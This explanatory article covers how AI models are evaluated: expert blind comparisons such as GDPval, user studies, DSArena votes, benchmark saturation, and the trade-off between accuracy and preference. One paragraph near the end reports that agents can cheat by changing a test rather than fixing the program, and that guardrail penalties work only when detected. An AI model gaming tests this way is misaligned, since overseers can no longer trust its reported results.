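The best-known blind comparison by professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Within each industry, OpenAI chose high-earning occupations in which people work mainly on a computer, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and estate agents.

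Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and completed each one. In one task, a concierge at a Hawaiian golf club must write an illustrated guide to managing reservations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had other professionals from the same occupations grade the results. The graders saw the request, any attached files, and unlabelled work by the professional and the model. They decided whether the model's work was better than, worse than or as good as the professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

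Two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, close to the 68% agreement between experts and ordinary voters on Search Arena, although the two figures treat ties differently. Experts can spend an hour grading and still often disagree. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it less reliable than the experts and says it doesn't replace them.

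In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The researchers' later conference poster, also called *GDPval*, puts the top model at about 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Counting ties raises these figures. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would match or beat the other 60% of the time, so a model as good as a professional would score above 50%. GPT-5.5's score is well above any plausible threshold for matching a professional.

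Presentation affects professionals' judgments too. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. On plain-text tasks, Claude won only 14% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, but Claude won 48% on PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The occupations also differ between formats, so layout may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers gave GPT-5 detailed instructions, largely about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the formatting problems were clear defects, such as the stray black squares that had previously appeared in over half of its PDFs.

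A win rate doesn't show how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this by assuming that a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task from scratch took 404. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. GPT-4o worked faster but won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have taken longer than working without it. Professionals reported the times behind the 404-minute figure themselves, and other professionals checked them.

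When other professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including 3% catastrophic, and better than the competing work 23% of the time.

### When a person uses the model

GDPval gives a model all the context it needs in one request, but ordinary users often leave some out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

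*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some participants were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them, while a control group used any source they liked.

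When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and sometimes didn't adopt the model's correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these problems.

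All three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only another trial with real users could show whether it does.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the productivity of 243 people writing code with help from seven language models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. Models with higher benchmark scores made people more productive, though the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score. Programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, so a company choosing among those models would have learned more from the benchmark than from asking programmers which one they liked.

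### Votes and report features on DSArena

*DSArena* collects blind votes on data-analysis reports and logs nine features of each report and the work behind it, so the votes can be compared with a record of what the models produced. The last column shows how the odds of winning change when a feature is one standard deviation higher and the models and the other eight features stay the same.

| Feature | Votes won by the report with more | Change in odds of winning |
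|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | +68% |
| Running time | 69.3% | +59% |
| Tables | 68.7% | +58% |
| Files | 67.2% | +24% |
| Words | 68.3% | −19% (not significant) |
| Pages | 50.4% | −27% (not significant) |

Users apparently rewarded thorough work that had many figures and tables, but didn't reward extra words when the other features were equal. The number for running time may be too high because it covers only completed comparisons, and impatient users who cancelled a slow run couldn't vote against it.

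None of the nine features measures whether the analysis was correct. To estimate this, the researchers had three language models judge 500 of the comparisons. Each judge agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 25 to 29.

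This is weak evidence that people put charts before correctness. Given the margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so users may have had no preference. The judges had also decided which report was more correct, so we would expect them to favour it. The reports answered users' own open-ended questions, so there was no answer key to check them against.

*DSArena* also reports that users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time in this sample, compared with 56.7% for the judges. But across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time, close to the judges' rate. They chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time in the sample and 50.4% overall. A random sample of 500 should be much closer to the full data, so either the sample was unusual or the researchers counted something differently. The difference between users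 and judges may be much smaller than it appears in the sample.

### Problems with task scores

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models when they all do very well on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its overall index in September for this reason. In October it cut the physics test CritPt from 70 questions to 40, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full test but 50% on the shorter one, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

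Changes like these also make it hard to track GDPval results over time. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings, which are not capped at 100%, from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 1760 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1748. Claude Opus 5.5 later took first place with 1866 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, but Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its overall index in October. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (2026).

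The same model can also get very different scores on one test. EconoTimes reports that Astra solved 62.7% of a set of abstract puzzles in one run and 99.9% in another, where it could carry its earlier reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' overall index at its low effort setting and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. Someone who uses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the performance that earned the top score.

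Tests can also contain mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous or wrong questions when it updated AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, in October 2026. If three of the official answers to a 50-question test were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 94%, and a model that repeated one of the mistakes would gain a point for it.

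Agents can also cheat, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. An agent that honestly solves 60% of its tasks and gets away with cheating on 30% of the rest would score 72%. Some tests penalise forbidden shortcuts. AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work in business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent violates one of the test's guardrails. This rule works only when the grader detects the violation, so it is worth checking how an agent got its result before trusting a pass.

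Task scores also depend on the choice of tasks. GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues and revisions after feedback. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake, because most early AI revenue will come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scored 12% on the paper's test of such fields. Tests with similar aims can also give different results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level on GDPval-AA, but Sol led by more than 12 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work.

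### What opinions still add

Some of what people want from a model can't be measured with a pass/fail test. Artificial Analysis uses human graders to rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads this test with 1318 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 1271, although Claude leads the overall index. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. Tone has no pass/fail test either. A correct reply to a grieving customer can still be cold, and the customer is the best judge of that.

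Opinions can also show how much effort a tool saves when the time saved is small or uncertain. One developer told METR that working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who find a tool tiring or unpleasant may stop using it, and then they no longer benefit from its accuracy. Users' behavior can also be informative. When *DSArena*'s users had one finished report and cancelled the other run, 80.6% of the cancellations came within ten minutes, so a model that needs 20 minutes may lose those users however good its reports are.

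### Reporting both results

AA-Briefcase, a test based on long office projects, scores the content and the presentation of the work separately. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating, but its rubric score was 42%, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company publishes these scores along with a rating that combines them. The order of two models in a combined rating can depend on how much weight each part gets.

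In a hypothetical evaluation, an employer gives 200 real requests to assistants A and B. A specialist checks every answer, and the employee who made the request chooses the answer they prefer. Neither the specialist nor the employee knows which assistant wrote which answer. The employer records the specialist's scores separately from the employees' choices.

| Specialist's finding | Requests | Employee chose A | Employee chose B |
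|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Only B is correct | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Both are correct | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| Both are wrong | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 84 | 116 |

Assistant A is correct on 70% of requests and assistant B on 60%, but B wins 58% of the votes. If the employer averages each assistant's accuracy and share of votes, B wins 59 to 56. If accuracy counts for two-thirds of the score, A wins 61 to 59. The winner therefore depends on how the employer weights the two measures.

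The separate results are more useful. When only one answer was correct, employees chose the wrong one in 30 of 80 cases, so the employer can't rely on them to catch errors. When both answers were correct, they chose B 60% of the time, so they value something about B's answers besides correctness. The employer could use A for contracts, where a missed error is expensive, and B for routine emails. It could also ask employees what they like about B's answers, instruct A to write that way, and repeat the test to see whether A gains votes without losing accuracy.
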